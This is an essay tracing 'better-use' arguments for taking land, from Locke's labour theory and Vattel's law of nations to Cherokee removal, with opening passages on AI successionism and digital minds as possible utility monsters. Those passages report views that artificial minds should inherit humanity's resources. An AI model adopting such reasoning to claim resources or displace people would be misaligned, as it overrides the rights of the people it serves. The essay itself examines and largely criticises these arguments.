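# Better-Use Arguments for Taking Land and Resources, from Locke to AI Successors

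## What a better-use argument claims, and the four forms it takes

A better-use argument is an argument that a resource, usually land, may or should pass from its present holders to others because the others would get more value from it. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, the English philosopher John Locke and the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel argued this way about land in America, and colonial governments and courts used the reasoning to take land from Indigenous peoples. City governments have used a modern version to clear homes for development, and some writers now apply the argument to artificial minds.

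An AI successor is an artificial mind, or a civilisation of them, that would take over humanity's place and resources. Émile Torres, in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), distinguishes such successors from the transformed, machine-merged humans whom many in Silicon Valley would prefer. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) is about a symposium on a "Worthy Successor" held by Dan Faggella, a supporter of AI successors. Supporters like him think that AI could spread consciousness and value much further than humans can. They argue partly that digital minds (minds that run on computers) would be cheap to copy and might have many more experiences in an hour than a human has. Both possibilities appear in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts.

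Nine cases show the range of the argument: Locke on unimproved land, Vattel and the removal of the Cherokee, the British claim to Australia, Māori land in New Zealand, homes in Detroit and New London, AI successors, unused resources in space, digital minds that come to need what humans hold, and the wild animals in the path of the Tellico Dam in Tennessee.

### Why the conclusion does not follow

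People who make a better-use argument claim that B may have a resource A holds because B would get more from it. A writer for ICT, a Native American news outlet, has called this the "right of the most productive user" and traced it to Locke. Crooked Timber's *Locke’s Theory of Just Expropriation and Kelo v. City of New London* (2015) interprets Locke as explaining how people may expropriate land that others already have, rather than how anyone first came to own it.

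As it stands, the argument has a gap. Even if B would get more from the thing than A does, whether B may take it depends on what right A has to it, and comparing their uses does not settle that. For example, a violinist does not own her neighbour's violin just because she plays better.

In *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a tyrant who takes a book from Derek, who would sell it for $2, and gives it to Amartya, who would pay $3. The two no longer need to haggle, and the book is now with the person who would pay more for it, so society is richer by one economic measure. Dworkin denied that this made the result better in any respect.

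A strict utilitarian might answer that there is no gap, because rights deserve respect only so far as respecting them increases welfare. That is a possible view, but it is itself a demanding premise about rights. Avery Kolers (2017) argues in *Latin America in Theories of Territorial Rights* that, within limits, we have to know who has the right to a place before we can tell what its best use is, especially where people measure improvement differently.

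### Four premises that could fill the gap

The no-title form adds the premise that unimproved resources have no owner, so taking them wrongs nobody. Title here means a right to hold a resource and exclude others from it. Locke held that people gain title to land by cultivating it. Before him, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius wrote that "uncultivated land ought not to be considered occupied", a line Lea Ypi quotes in *What's Wrong with Colonialism*. But in *The General Rights of Things*, a chapter of his treatise on war and peace, Grotius also denied that land is waste merely because a people has never divided it into private plots. He counted forests and wild mountains among the things a whole people can own.

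A better-use argument therefore depends heavily on what counts as use. Some recent theorists have loosened Locke's test so that hunters and nomads can pass it, and Kolers thinks this leads to a dilemma: either nomads still fail, and the test permits others to take the land they live from, or practically any way of living on land passes, and the test no longer decides anything. People can also use the same theory to argue for opposite sides. Ferguson and Veneziani describe the standard objection to colonialism as an appeal to territorial rights that Indigenous peoples had acquired, and note the critics' reply that theories of acquisition historically helped to justify colonialism.

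The surplus form is more favorable to the holders. Under it, they own what they use or need, and others may take the rest. Emer de Vattel wrote in *Law of Nations* that nature gives no nation a right to appropriate a country "except for the purpose of making use of it". This rule counts against a king's claim to half a continent based on planting a flag, but Vattel also applied it to hunting peoples, who he thought held more land than they needed. ICT quotes a popular version from the actor John Wayne, who spoke of "great numbers of people who needed new land" and of Indians "selfishly trying to keep it for themselves".

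The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Territorial Rights and Territorial Justice* describes a present-day version of the surplus form, held by Mathias Risse. Risse starts from the idea that humanity owns the earth in common. He argues that a state underuses its territory when its population is low relative to the value of its natural resources, compared with other states, and that such a state may not shut out would-be migrants. His critics object that this view favours intensive use and ignores the many other ways people relate to a place.

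Someone who uses the override form accepts that the holders have a full right but argues that a large enough gain justifies taking the resource anyway, usually with compensation. Eminent domain, the state's power to take private property for public use on payment, is a familiar example. Grotius also allowed people to take or destroy another's property, but on the ground of necessity rather than greater gain. Neighbours may pull down a house to stop a fire, and a starving man may take food if he has first tried a magistrate or asked the owner, the owner is not in equal need, and he makes restitution when he can. Grotius repeats Cicero's question whether a wise man dying of hunger may take the food of someone "who is good for nothing", and Cicero's answer, "By no means".

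If only the size of the gain matters, the override form also sets no limit on what the holders can lose. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom suggest that some digital minds could be what the philosopher Robert Nozick called utility monsters. These beings gain so much more than others lose that maximising total welfare would seem to require sacrificing everyone else to them.

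In the last form, surrender, the holders keep their right to the resource and nobody may force them to give it up, but they ought to do so. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that humanity should let itself die out so that its resources can support artificial creatures with better lives. Shiller rules out imposing this on living people against their wishes. His argument rests on the principle that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, and he leaves open whether humanity would be wrong to refuse.

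A translator's choice of words can change which form an argument takes. In the English version of Grotius that Ypi quotes, foreigners have "a right" to take possession of deserted and unproductive soil, which is the no-title form. In the version of *The General Rights of Things*, a sovereign who lets strangers settle on waste land at their request performs "an act of common humanity", which is much closer to surrender.

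### Owning a field and governing a country

Grotius added that the host sovereign keeps all the rights of sovereignty over the land the settlers receive. He was separating title, or ownership, from jurisdiction, which is the right to make and enforce law in a territory. A Canadian who buys a field in France acquires title to it, but the field remains part of France and subject to French taxes and planning law.

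According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers of territory generally treat jurisdiction as the central territorial right, with control over resources and borders attached to it. *Global Justice and Territory*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, summarizes Cara Nine's theory, which describes territorial rights as higher-order rights, meaning rights to change what property rights there are. For example, a landowner can decide what to plant, while a legislature can decide whether anyone may own land at all.

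Theorists disagree about whether property or jurisdiction comes first. Locke held that people own land before any state exists and bring it under a government when they agree to form one. Others think jurisdiction has to come first, because law settles how people can acquire and transfer property. If Locke is right, someone making a better-use argument can strongly support the claim that a people has no territory to govern by showing that it owns no land. If jurisdiction comes first, a people could govern a forest that nobody owns.

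Vattel treated property and sovereignty as one question when he wrote that the law of nations would not acknowledge the "property and sovereignty" of a nation over land that it merely claimed. But evidence about crops is relevant at most to who owns the land. The fact that farmers could grow more corn in a valley is no reason for them to make laws for the hunters who live there. Ypi goes further and holds that colonialism is wrong because it imposes a political association that denies some of its members equal and reciprocal terms, not because it takes territory. A colonial power could commit that wrong while settling almost nobody on the land, and using the land more productively would not excuse it.

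### Whether the use is better, by whose measure, and who decides

Even with a premise about rights in place, someone still has to show that the newcomers' use is better. This is difficult because outsiders can miss what the present holders do. The Nukak, an Amazonian people in Colombia, move camp often, and the food waste they leave behind composts and grows into what the archaeologist Gustavo Politis called "wild orchards". Kolers uses the case to show that a patch of forest that seems naturally rich may be the product of generations of work. The newcomers' yield also has to be assessed over the long term, since a mine that poisons the soil can produce more than a forest for twenty years and nothing afterwards.

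Even if both sides agreed on the facts, they would still have to choose how to measure use. Food per acre, market price and the number of people a place supports can each give a different ranking, and none of them accounts for the value of a burial ground. A follower of Locke would consider the Nukak's forest empty, but Nukak visitors to an industrial city would find nothing to eat and nowhere to sleep. In Vox, Sigal Samuel makes a related objection to AI successors, asking "more valuable to whom?" Kolers proposes that each community set its own standard of what makes a place full, then show that it meets that standard and can go on meeting it. This removes the bias towards farming, but he admits that two groups may both succeed in the same place, in which case his test doesn't decide between them.

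In most of the colonial cases, the people who judged the use of the land were the people who wanted it, or their courts. Kolers describes a court that hears several claimants to a fertile patch, while the nomads who made it fertile are not a party to the dispute and may not even know of it. Unlike Locke, the seventeenth-century German jurist Samuel Pufendorf held that nobody could appropriate part of the common stock without the consent of the other co-owners, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This requirement gives everyone with a claim some say.

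### A hundred people on a thousand acres

Suppose 100 people live by hunting and gathering on 1,000 acres. Each acre gives them 1 unit of food a year, so each person has 10 units, which is just what a person needs. Newcomers with ploughs would get 10 units an acre, or 10,000 in all, a gain of 9,000.

Under the no-title form, the newcomers may take all 1,000 acres and owe nothing for them, so any payment would be a gift. They have to assume that ploughing creates ownership and hunting does not. Given that assumption, the size of the gain hardly matters, and they could take the land even if their ploughs yielded only 2 units an acre. The only limit is Locke's proviso that whoever takes from the common stock must leave "enough, and as good" for others. The newcomers violate it if the hundred lose their livelihood and have no equally good way to live.

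The surplus form's answer depends almost entirely on how the hundred are supposed to live. As hunters they need 1,000 units, and so all 1,000 of their acres, which leaves no surplus for the newcomers to take. If they ploughed, they could feed themselves from 100 acres, and the newcomers could take the other 900 without payment. To justify taking those 900 acres, a defender of the surplus form has to assume that the hundred must give up hunting. Dividing the land by headcount, in the spirit of Risse's ratio, requires the same assumption. With 400 newcomers there would be 2 acres for each person, and the hundred would keep 200. Each of them would get 20 units by ploughing that land but only 2 by hunting on it, too little to survive on.

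In the override form, the size of the gain matters. The newcomers may take everything if 9,000 extra units is enough to outweigh the right of the hundred, and someone has to decide how much is enough. Suppose the newcomers give the hundred 1,000 units a year in compensation, so that the hundred eat as before and the newcomers keep 9,000. This leaves nobody worse off only if food was all the hundred got from the land. The hundred also now depend on the compensation instead of feeding themselves, and if it stops they have nothing to fall back on. The newcomers are not secure either. If a third group could get 100 units an acre, the same reasoning would justify removing the newcomers, who under the no-title form would by now be safe as owners.

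Under the surrender form, the newcomers may not take any land without agreement. They can argue at most that the hundred ought to leave, and on Shiller's principle even that holds only if the hundred would lose comparatively little by leaving. Giving up their whole livelihood without payment would not be a small loss, though a secure payment and somewhere good to go might make the loss small enough.

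A better-use argument, in any of its four forms, matters only when the newcomers do not ask for the land or the hundred refuse. Newcomers who really can make so much better use of the land can offer a rent that benefits both sides, since any rent between 1,000 and 10,000 units a year would leave each with more food than it would have without the deal. If the hundred refuse 5,000 units, they might be holding out for 8,000, but the land might also be worth something to them that nobody has counted. If they agree to let the newcomers farm, the newcomers gain the use of the land but not its government, so they will farm under the hunters' laws unless the bargain covers government too.

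## Locke on unimproved land in America

Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689) is mainly an argument against absolute monarchy. In its fifth chapter, "Of Property" (§§25–51), Locke asks how anyone could come to own anything if God gave the earth to all people in common. He explains ownership without supposing that everyone agreed to it, because people would have starved if they had needed the consent of all mankind before they ate (§28).

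### From acorns to fields

Locke starts from the claim that each person owns himself, and so owns his labour. When he takes something out of its natural state, he mixes his labour with it and makes it his (§27). Someone who gathers acorns under an oak owns them as soon as he picks them up. By the same rule, a deer belongs to the "Indian" who kills it (§30), though the forest it lived in remains common.

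Locke argues that people acquire land in the same way, by working it. A man owns as much as he "Tills, Plants, Improves, Cultivates, and can use the Product of" (§32). Locke adds that God commanded people to subdue the earth, so a farmer who clears a field is doing his duty as well as feeding himself. Herders can also acquire land by enclosing pasture (§38), but Locke's list does not include hunting. He thought that Abraham's people, who wandered with their flocks, left much of the land in common, as Americans did.

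Locke explains his proviso about leaving "enough, and as good" (§27) by comparing a farmer who takes land to a man who takes a long drink from a river and leaves the whole river for the next person (§33). He thinks the farmer needs nobody's consent because others lose nothing if they can still get as much as before.

Locke also says that a person may not take more than he can use before it spoils, and that anything beyond that belongs to others (§31). He applies the rule to land too. If the grass inside a man's fence rots or his fruit perishes unpicked, the ground counts as waste and anyone else may take it (§38), so an English settler could lose even a field he had fenced.

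Spoilage keeps holdings small until people start using money. Gold and silver do not rot, so a farmer can grow more than he eats, sell the rest and keep the proceeds without wasting anything (§§46–50). Locke holds that people who accept money have tacitly agreed to unequal holdings. He imagines a man with 100,000 acres of excellent, well-stocked land in the middle of America and no market to sell to. The man would have no reason to farm most of the land and would let that part go back to the common (§48).

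Locke says that nations that use money have agreed on borders and given up their claims to one another's land, but that great tracts remain whose inhabitants have not joined in the use of "their common Money" (§45). He argues that these tracts still lie in common because they are more than the inhabitants "do, or can make use of". This passage comes close to the surplus form of the better-use argument. His rule about tilling is the no-title form, and it applies even if the people living there need all of the land.

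Locke knew that Americans had a medium of exchange. David Armitage (2004), in *John Locke, Carolina, and the Two Treatises of Government*, quotes a later passage from §184 that mentions the "Wampompeke of the Americans", shell beads that Locke thought would be worthless to a European ruler. The Americans lacked a currency that Europeans would accept, but that seems irrelevant to whether they owned their land.

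### Ninety acres for mankind

Locke argues in §37 that a man who encloses and cultivates land gives something to everyone else. He estimates that such land yields ten times as much as equally rich land left in common, so a man who lives off ten enclosed acres instead of a hundred wild ones may be said "to give ninety acres to Mankind". He then calls this estimate very low and offers larger ones.

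| Section | Comparison | Ratio | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| §37 | An enclosed acre and an equally rich acre in common | 10 to 1 | Provisions |
| §37 | Ten acres in Devonshire and a thousand in America | 100 to 1 | "Conveniencies" of life |
| §43 | An acre of English wheat and an equally good acre in America | More than 1,000 to 1 | Price in England |

Locke's figure of ninety acres follows if an acre of common land yields 1 unit of provisions and an enclosed acre yields 10. A man who used to get 100 units from 100 acres can then get them from 10, which leaves 90 for other people. If an enclosed acre yielded 100 units, he would need only one acre and would leave 99.

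Locke's arithmetic works for someone who was already living off the hundred acres, such as a hunter who takes up farming. A settler from Devonshire was using none of them. If he encloses 10 acres of a hunter's 100, he gets 100 units, while the hunter's supply falls from 100 to 90. Total output rises from 100 to 190, but the settler gets all of the gain. He could make up the hunter's loss by giving him 10 units and still keep 90, but Locke's rule doesn't require him to. Locke would probably reply that the hunter can find equally good land elsewhere, which depends on how much spare land there is.

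Money also makes the farmer less likely to leave the other ninety acres to mankind. Once he can sell his surplus, the spoilage rule no longer stops him from enclosing them too. Locke expects something like this, writing that a man who has money and neighbours to trade with will "begin presently to enlarge his Possessions" (§49).

Locke's figures are weak evidence. He reports no measurements from America, and he puts the Devonshire comparison as a question to the reader. For the largest ratio, he switches to English prices. He says an English acre that bears twenty bushels of wheat is worth £5 a year, while the American acre might not be worth a penny if everything an Indian got from it were "valued, and sold here". There were 1,200 pence in £5, so the arithmetic is right. But the price of a meal in England is a poor measure of what it is worth to the family that eats it in America. The £5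 is also a gross figure. Locke lists the ploughmen, ox-breakers, iron workers and bakers whose labour goes into a loaf, but he subtracts none of their costs.

All three ratios measure output per acre. Where land is plentiful and people are few, output per acre is a poor measure of how well anyone lives, and a day's hunting might feed a family better than a day's ploughing. Locke does compare living standards when he writes that a king in America "feeds, lodges, and is clad worse than a day Labourer in England" (§41). On food, at least, he had seen evidence to the contrary. *One Body of People* (Smith 2018) quotes a 1670 memorandum in which Locke noted that Indians were feeding the Carolina settlers and helping them to plant. Another report from Carolina described Native farmers growing two or three crops of corn a year, and by Locke's own test those farmers owned their fields.

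### English commons and American hunting grounds

This argument would not let an English villager fence off part of the village common. Locke says in §35 that doing so requires the consent of all the other commoners, for two reasons. First, the common exists by compact, under the law of the land, so it is the joint property of the parish or the country even though nobody has tilled it. Second, the remaining land would not be as good for the other commoners as the whole was "when they could all make use of the whole".

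Locke's two reasons against enclosing English commons could also protect a hunting ground. A people may have rules about who hunts where, and hunters who range over a whole valley lose more than a few acres when someone fences the river bank. Locke distinguished the cases by saying that English commons lie in a populous country with government, money and commerce. He said that things were "quite otherwise" in the first ages of the world, and he thought that much of America was still in that condition.

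The first reason then depends on whether Americans had governments that could make compacts. As Armitage notes, Locke cites the Spanish writer José de Acosta for the claim that many parts of America had no government, and calls Indian kings little more than generals. But in a journal note quoted in Paul Corcoran's *John Locke on the Possession of Land*, Locke also wrote that Indian kings held authority by consent and persuasion, for the public good. That is very like the government he wanted for England. The second reason does not depend on government, and Locke can set it aside only if America has so much spare land that hunters would not miss what the farmers take.

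Pufendorf, whom Locke was reading in 1681, agreed with Grotius that undivided land can belong to a whole people, which would have protected the hunters. Smith thinks chapter V is partly a reply to him. In Smith's reading, Locke allows a people to hold undivided land if it has the laws and commerce to manage it and if other nations accept its borders. The last condition is strange to apply to America, because some of the nations that had to accept the inhabitants' borders wanted the land themselves.

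Locke also says he has heard that in Spain a man may plough neglected land he does not own, and that the inhabitants feel indebted to him for the extra corn, though he lays no stress on the story (§36). The Spaniards in the story permit the ploughing, whereas on Locke's account a settler in America does not need permission.

Outside chapter V, Locke argues that even a conqueror in a just war may not take the land of the defeated from their descendants. Corcoran quotes §184, where Locke denies that any damage done in war gives a victor the power to "dispossess the posterity of the vanquished". But the same section makes an exception where there is more land than the inhabitants possess and use, and there anyone may make use of the waste. A farmer who has no quarrel with a Native people may therefore take the hunting ground next to its cornfields, although even an army that defeats that people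 may not take the cornfields themselves.

### The argument before Locke

Other writers had made similar arguments long before Locke. In Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), the Utopians think it just to make war on people who leave land unused but keep out others who need it to live. Armitage regards this as the first modern version of the argument from cultivation. Corcoran objects that *Utopia* is a satire and that historians should not treat it as a plan for colonies. More may not have endorsed the Utopians' view, but the passage shows that the argument existed by 1516.

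By 1633 Massachusetts law contained something close to the rule Locke would publish more than fifty years later. The General Court, which governed the colony, ordered that Indians had a just right to land they had "possessed and improved, by subduing the same", and cited Genesis as its authority. According to Thomas in *Massachusetts' Policy Toward the Indians*, the order also said that other land was the just right of the English who held grants from the court, and that anyone who bought land from an Indian without the court's licence would forfeit it.

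John Winthrop, the colony's governor, called such land *vacuum domicilium*, meaning land empty of inhabitants. Some modern scholars treat the phrase as a principle of Roman law that guided English policy. Corcoran searched Roman law, Grotius and the royal charters for it and did not find it. He traces it to Winthrop and a few other Puritans, and notes that Winthrop at other times based his claim on having bought the land from its Indian owners.

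Roger Williams, a dissenting minister in Salem, rejected the colony's claim because he held that the land belonged to the Indians and that the king had no right to grant it. Winthrop replied by asking what title Williams had to his own property if neither the royal charter, nor vacancy, nor the good will of the natives could give one. Corcoran reports that Williams held a house and ten acres in Salem. The reply may have embarrassed Williams, but even if he had no title to his ten acres, it would not follow that the colony had a title to the rest.

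Colonists often acted as though Williams were right. The Massachusetts company told its agent to buy out any Indian who claimed land within its grant. Corcoran also cites the legal historian James Springer, who studied New England's court records and found that judges generally recognised Indian rights even in unimproved land. Sermons and political tracts from the same period give a much harsher impression.

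### Carolina in the summer of 1682

From 1669 to 1675, Locke was secretary to the Lords Proprietors of Carolina, the men to whom Charles II had granted the colony. He also helped draft its Fundamental Constitutions, which gave every freeman absolute power over his slaves. Historians had trouble connecting this colonial work with chapter V of the *Second Treatise* because he wrote the book several years after he left the post.

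Armitage found a connection in a printed copy of the Constitutions from January 1682. Locke and two others had marked it up to prepare a new version that August, amending or replacing more than a quarter of the articles. Locke spent that June and July at the London house of the Earl of Shaftesbury, his patron and one of the Proprietors.

Armitage infers that Locke probably wrote chapter V at about the same time. Locke cites the Bible there in a style he adopted late in his career, and the chapter interrupts a discussion of power and liberty that runs through the chapters on either side. In 1685 Locke also wrote a coded letter about manuscripts he had left in England, and described the smallest as containing nuts, acorns, shining pebbles and ambergris, which appear together only in chapter V. This evidence does not fix the date, but it makes it likely that Locke had Carolina in mind when he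 wrote about American land. It does not show what he wanted the chapter to achieve, and Armitage warns against reading the book through its colonial references alone.

Locke had also changed his theory of property, which in 1677–78 he still based on compact, as Grotius had. That theory raises the question of whether Native peoples were parties to the compact, and Armitage thinks the labour theory suited a colony that did not always treat them as able to make one. Few other justifications remained. Under the Constitutions, the natives' idolatry gave settlers no right to expel them, and English writers had come to think that conquest could give a ruler authority over people but not ownership of their land. Cultivation was the best argument left, and the royal grants already described Carolina as untilled.

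Armitage also points to an article that banned settlers from getting land from the natives by purchase or gift. He takes it as a sign that contracts in Carolina held only among the English. But Smith reports that the Proprietors reserved the right to negotiate land purchases for themselves, and that Shaftesbury obtained written title from the Native people who claimed the land. These purchases suggest that the Proprietors banned private purchases because they wanted to be the only buyers, not because they thought the natives had nothing to sell.

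### Bulkley and the Mohegan hunting grounds

In 1725 John Bulkley, a minister in Connecticut, used Locke's theory in a dispute between the Mohegans and the colony over the tribe's traditional hunting grounds. The colony said the tribe had given up the land in treaties and deeds, while the tribe told a series of royal commissions that it still held title. Bulkley made his case in the preface to a book of poems by Roger Wolcott that included a verse history of the colony. According to the preface's editor, Bulkley drew heavily on Locke to argue that the Mohegans had no title because they had not laboured on the land.

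This gave the colonists a claim that did not depend on treaties, purchases or a grant from the Crown, but it also undercut the colony's case. If the Mohegans had never owned the hunting grounds, they could not have sold them, and Connecticut's deeds were worthless. On Locke's rule, settlers who had ploughed fields there would own those fields, but anyone who had left land granted by the colony as forest would own no more of it than the Mohegans did.

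Conroy (1993), in *The Defense of Indian Land Rights*, writes that the Mohegans' allies, the Mason family and its supporters, wanted the Crown to champion Indian rights so that they could gain control of Indian land themselves. In 1743 a narrow majority of royal commissioners decided that the tribe had no right to its traditional territory beyond what Connecticut had set aside for it. The Privy Council, the king's highest court for the colonies, finally dismissed the case in 1773. Connecticut's lawyers had relied mainly on conquest and purchase. They also mentioned improvement, but more to strengthen the settlers' claims than to deny that the Mohegans had ever had a claim to the land. Locke's theory was therefore part of the controversy, but it did not decide the case.

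### What Locke meant to defend

James Tully and Barbara Arneil read chapter V as a defence of English colonisation. Arneil argues that Locke knew Indians could claim land by occupying it, and that he devised a new definition of property to exclude them. Tully argues that Locke judged Native societies by European institutions, so that land used for hunting counted as vacant. The text gives their reading a good deal of support. Locke calls America "uncultivated wast" and its people "needy and wretched" (§37), and he says a family planting in its "vacant places" would give nobody reason to complain (§36). Arneil's claim about Locke's motive is harder to establish. Locke also wanted to argue that kings may not seize property, for which he needed property to exist before government, and this purpose alone would explain much of the chapter.

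Smith denies that Locke wanted to take land from Native peoples as a punishment for savagery or waste. He argues that Locke was more worried about the settlers. The Proprietors complained that colonists were lazy, ran up debts and claimed large tracts they could not plant. Smith thinks Locke had these colonists in mind when he wrote about the "Quarrelsom and Contentious" (§34) and about grass rotting inside a fence (§38). He may well be right about the second passage, because Locke did not think American hunters had fences. But the passages about needy inhabitants, poor kings and people without common money are plainly about Native Americans.

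Smith also relies on §26, where Locke calls the Indian "a Tenant in common". Smith cites a modern paraphrase by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, which calls the Indians joint tenants and adds the words "of their territory". Locke has just said that wild fruits and animals belong to "Mankind in common", so the Indian shares the forest with everyone, including the English.

The Proprietors' policies are better evidence for Smith. The Proprietors told colonists not to settle within two and a half miles of Indian towns, which would protect a town's fields but not much of its hunting. They also preferred buying land to conquering it. Shaftesbury's biographer, whom Smith quotes, says they found purchase "more humane, cheaper, and less troublesome", and two of those reasons concern the Proprietors' own convenience. Smith accepts that Locke did not think Native peoples owned all their uncultivated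 land, and that enclosing hunting land without payment would be a form of dispossession. He thinks Locke expected there to be room for both farms and hunting.

Corcoran goes further and presents Locke as a defender of Native land rights. He is right that *vacuum domicilium* was not Locke's phrase, and that colonists who settled in the 1630s could not have relied on a book from 1689. But his case relies on the chapters about conquest, which defend a people's right to what it already owns. They do not establish that a people owns land it has never tilled. Tully made this objection, citing Locke's remark about land that the inhabitants do not use. Corcoran calls the objection "risible" because Locke was condemning conquest, but that condemnation does not cover a settler who fences a forest in peacetime.

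Corcoran also argues that Locke, who owned 195 books on the New World, must have known that Native peoples farmed, governed themselves and sold land to colonists. If so, chapter V is harder to defend, because Locke left nearly all of that out of his description of America.

All these readers could agree that Locke protects a Native farmer's field. They differ over the hunting grounds, where his argument depends on his belief that the world had enough land for twice its inhabitants (§36). If land ran short, his proviso would forbid further taking, but chapter V does not say who would decide when that had happened. Locke wrote in another context that people without a common judge are "partial to themselves" (§125), and a settler deciding whether he has left enough for the hunters is judging his own case.

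## Vattel's law of nations and the removal of the Cherokee

About seventy years after Locke explained how a person comes to own a field, Vattel asked in *The Law of Nations* (1758) how much of the earth a whole people may keep for itself. He followed the German philosopher Christian Wolff in treating nations as persons in a state of nature, with no government above them. On this view, the natural law that binds individuals also binds nations, with some changes to suit them.

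### A nation's duty to farm

Vattel argues in §81 that the earth is meant to feed its inhabitants and cannot do so unless they till it. He concludes that natural law obliges every nation to cultivate "the land that has fallen to its share". He thinks people could live by hunting or herding when the population was small, but that the world has become too crowded. In §209 he writes that the earth could not support a tenth of its present inhabitants if every nation lived by hunting, fishing and gathering wild fruit.

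Vattel concludes that peoples who still hunt "usurp" more land than they would need if they did a reasonable amount of work. He says they have no reason to complain if nations that are "more industrious and too closely confined" take part of it. He calls the conquest of Peru and Mexico "a notorious usurpation" because those were civilised empires, but says the peoples further north "rather ranged through than inhabited" their land.

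Locke's argument gives a settler ownership of a farm, while Vattel's also gives the settler's nation the right to govern the land. Vattel divides a nation's right over its territory into "domain" and "empire" (§204), which roughly correspond to title and jurisdiction. A nation that takes possession of ownerless country acquires both at once (§205), and its colony becomes part of the state (§210). Hunters who lose land because they do not farm it therefore also lose the right to govern it.

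Most of this is the surplus form of the better-use argument, since Vattel lets a nation keep the land it needs and can "settle and cultivate". But in §209 he also says that the "unsettled habitation" of wandering peoples is not "a true and legal possession". That is closer to the no-title form and would let Europeans take nearly all the land. Vattel concludes only that they may take part of the country and confine the Indians "within narrower limits".

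Vattel holds European governments to the same limit when they claim uninhabited land (§208). He notes that navigators ignored both the monuments left by earlier ships and the popes' division of much of the world between Castile and Portugal. He praises the English puritans of New England, who bought land from the Indians even though they had a royal charter, and William Penn, who did the same in Pennsylvania (§209). He calls this "moderation", which suggests he thought they paid more than they owed.

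Vattel also limits the nation that wants more land, which may expand only to the extent that its own land cannot supply its needs (§81). He describes Spain as the most fertile and worst cultivated country in Europe (§79), so by this rule the Spanish should have cultivated Spain before seeking farmland abroad. He also wants sovereigns to suppress or cut back rights of common that stop owners from enclosing their land (§78), whereas Locke left English commons alone. Vattel is more consistent than Locke here because he demands cultivation at home as well as in America. But he offers no evidence that the people of Europe were "too closely pent up at home".

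Within a country, the sovereign can decide how much cultivation is enough, but nobody has that authority between nations. In §91, on trade, Vattel says a nation has a right to buy goods it needs from another that has no use for them. But he concludes from the lack of such an authority that the owner alone judges whether he has a use for them, and that a buyer refused without good reason may complain but may not use force. This is hard to reconcile with §209.

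If the trade rule applied to land, Europeans could offer to buy hunting grounds but would have to accept a refusal. Vattel could reply that §91 protects only what people own, and that hunters do not own land they do not need. But that reply lets Europeans decide how much land hunters need, and Vattel denies buyers that power in §91.

### Farmers and hunters in American law

Gregg (2003), in *A Measure of History*, describes Vattel's book as an influential statement of the reasoning behind Cherokee removal. Americans had used similar reasoning long before the removal. In December 1802 John Quincy Adams, a future president, questioned the "right of a huntsman to the forest of a thousand miles" in an oration honouring the Pilgrims at Plymouth, Massachusetts. He asked whether a few hundred people could keep land that might feed millions, but he accepted that Indians owned their cultivated fields,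 their houses and enough land to live on.

The Supreme Court declined to rule on the argument in 1823. Thomas Johnson had bought land in what is now Illinois and Indiana from the Piankeshaw in the 1770s, and William M'Intosh had bought the same land from the United States in 1818. The University of Minnesota Law Library's *Johnson v. M'Intosh* explains that Johnson's heirs sued to eject M'Intosh. In *Johnson & Graham v. M'Intosh*, Chief Justice John Marshall ruled against them and wrote that the court would "not enter into the controversy" over whether farmers, merchants and manufacturers have a right, on abstract principles, to expel hunters.

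Marshall relied on discovery instead. European nations all wanted American land, he explained, and to avoid fighting one another they agreed that discovery gave a government title against other European governments. The inhabitants remained "the rightful occupants of the soil" and could use it as they pleased, but they could sell it only to the discovering nation or its successor. Johnson had therefore bought nothing that an American court could recognise. Marshall wrote frankly that European rulers "found no difficulty in convincing themselves" that civilisation and Christianity amply compensated the inhabitants for their lost independence.

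Unlike Vattel's rule, this one treats hunters as rightful occupants of forest they have never tilled, and it gives European governments claims to inland country where almost none of their subjects live. Marshall noted that France had claimed all of Canada when very few French people lived there. He did find "some excuse, if not justification" for European practice in the habits of the Indians, and said that leaving them in possession would have left the country a wilderness. But he offered this better-use argument as mitigation, and the legal result did not depend on it.

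### Georgia and the Cherokee Nation

By the 1820s the Cherokee Nation held land in Georgia, Alabama, Tennessee and North Carolina. For a generation, federal agents had encouraged its people to take up farming. Benjamin Hawkins, the superintendent of the southern tribes, said in 1807 that he planned to lead the Indian "from hunting to the pastoral life, to agriculture". Gregg's *Market Orientation and the Multifactor Productivity of Cherokee Indian Farmers Before Removal* (2005) quotes this speech and notes that in 1827 the Cherokees adopted a written constitution with three branches of government. In 1828 they began to publish a newspaper, the *Cherokee Phoenix*, in English and in a script that a Cherokee named Sequoyah had invented.

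Georgia extended its own laws over the part of the Cherokee Nation inside its borders. In December 1830 the state passed an act to stop people exercising power "under pretext of authority from the Cherokee Indians and their laws", to keep white people from living among the Cherokee, and to provide a guard for the gold mines. These aims appear in the act's long title, as given in the U.S. Supreme Court's report of *Worcester v. State*.

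Earlier that year Congress had passed the Indian Removal Act, which let the president exchange land west of the Mississippi for Indian land in the East. President Andrew Jackson defended the policy in his message to Congress that December. He asked what good man would prefer a country "covered with forests and ranged by a few thousand savages" to a republic of cities and prosperous farms with more than twelve million people. He also compared the Indians' journey to that of American settlers, thousands of whom left their birthplaces every year for new homes in the West, though the settlers went by choice.

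Samuel Worcester, a missionary from Vermont, lived in Cherokee country without the licence that Georgia required, and a state court sentenced him to four years' hard labour. Deciding his appeal in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), Marshall asked whether "nature, or the great Creator of all things" had given farmers and manufacturers rights over hunters and fishermen. He again gave no direct answer, and said that "power, war, conquest, give rights" that the world comes to accept. But he read the right of discovery more narrowly than he had in 1823. It gave a European nation only the exclusive right to buy what the inhabitants were willing to sell, and it could not cancel the rights of people who had never agreed to it.

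Marshall also considered a 1785 treaty that called the Cherokees' territory their "hunting ground". He thought it did not concern the United States whether the Cherokees hunted on all of it or had villages and cornfields there. Their rights came from long possession and treaties, so those rights did not depend on farming. He held that the Cherokee Nation was a distinct community where Georgia's laws had no force.

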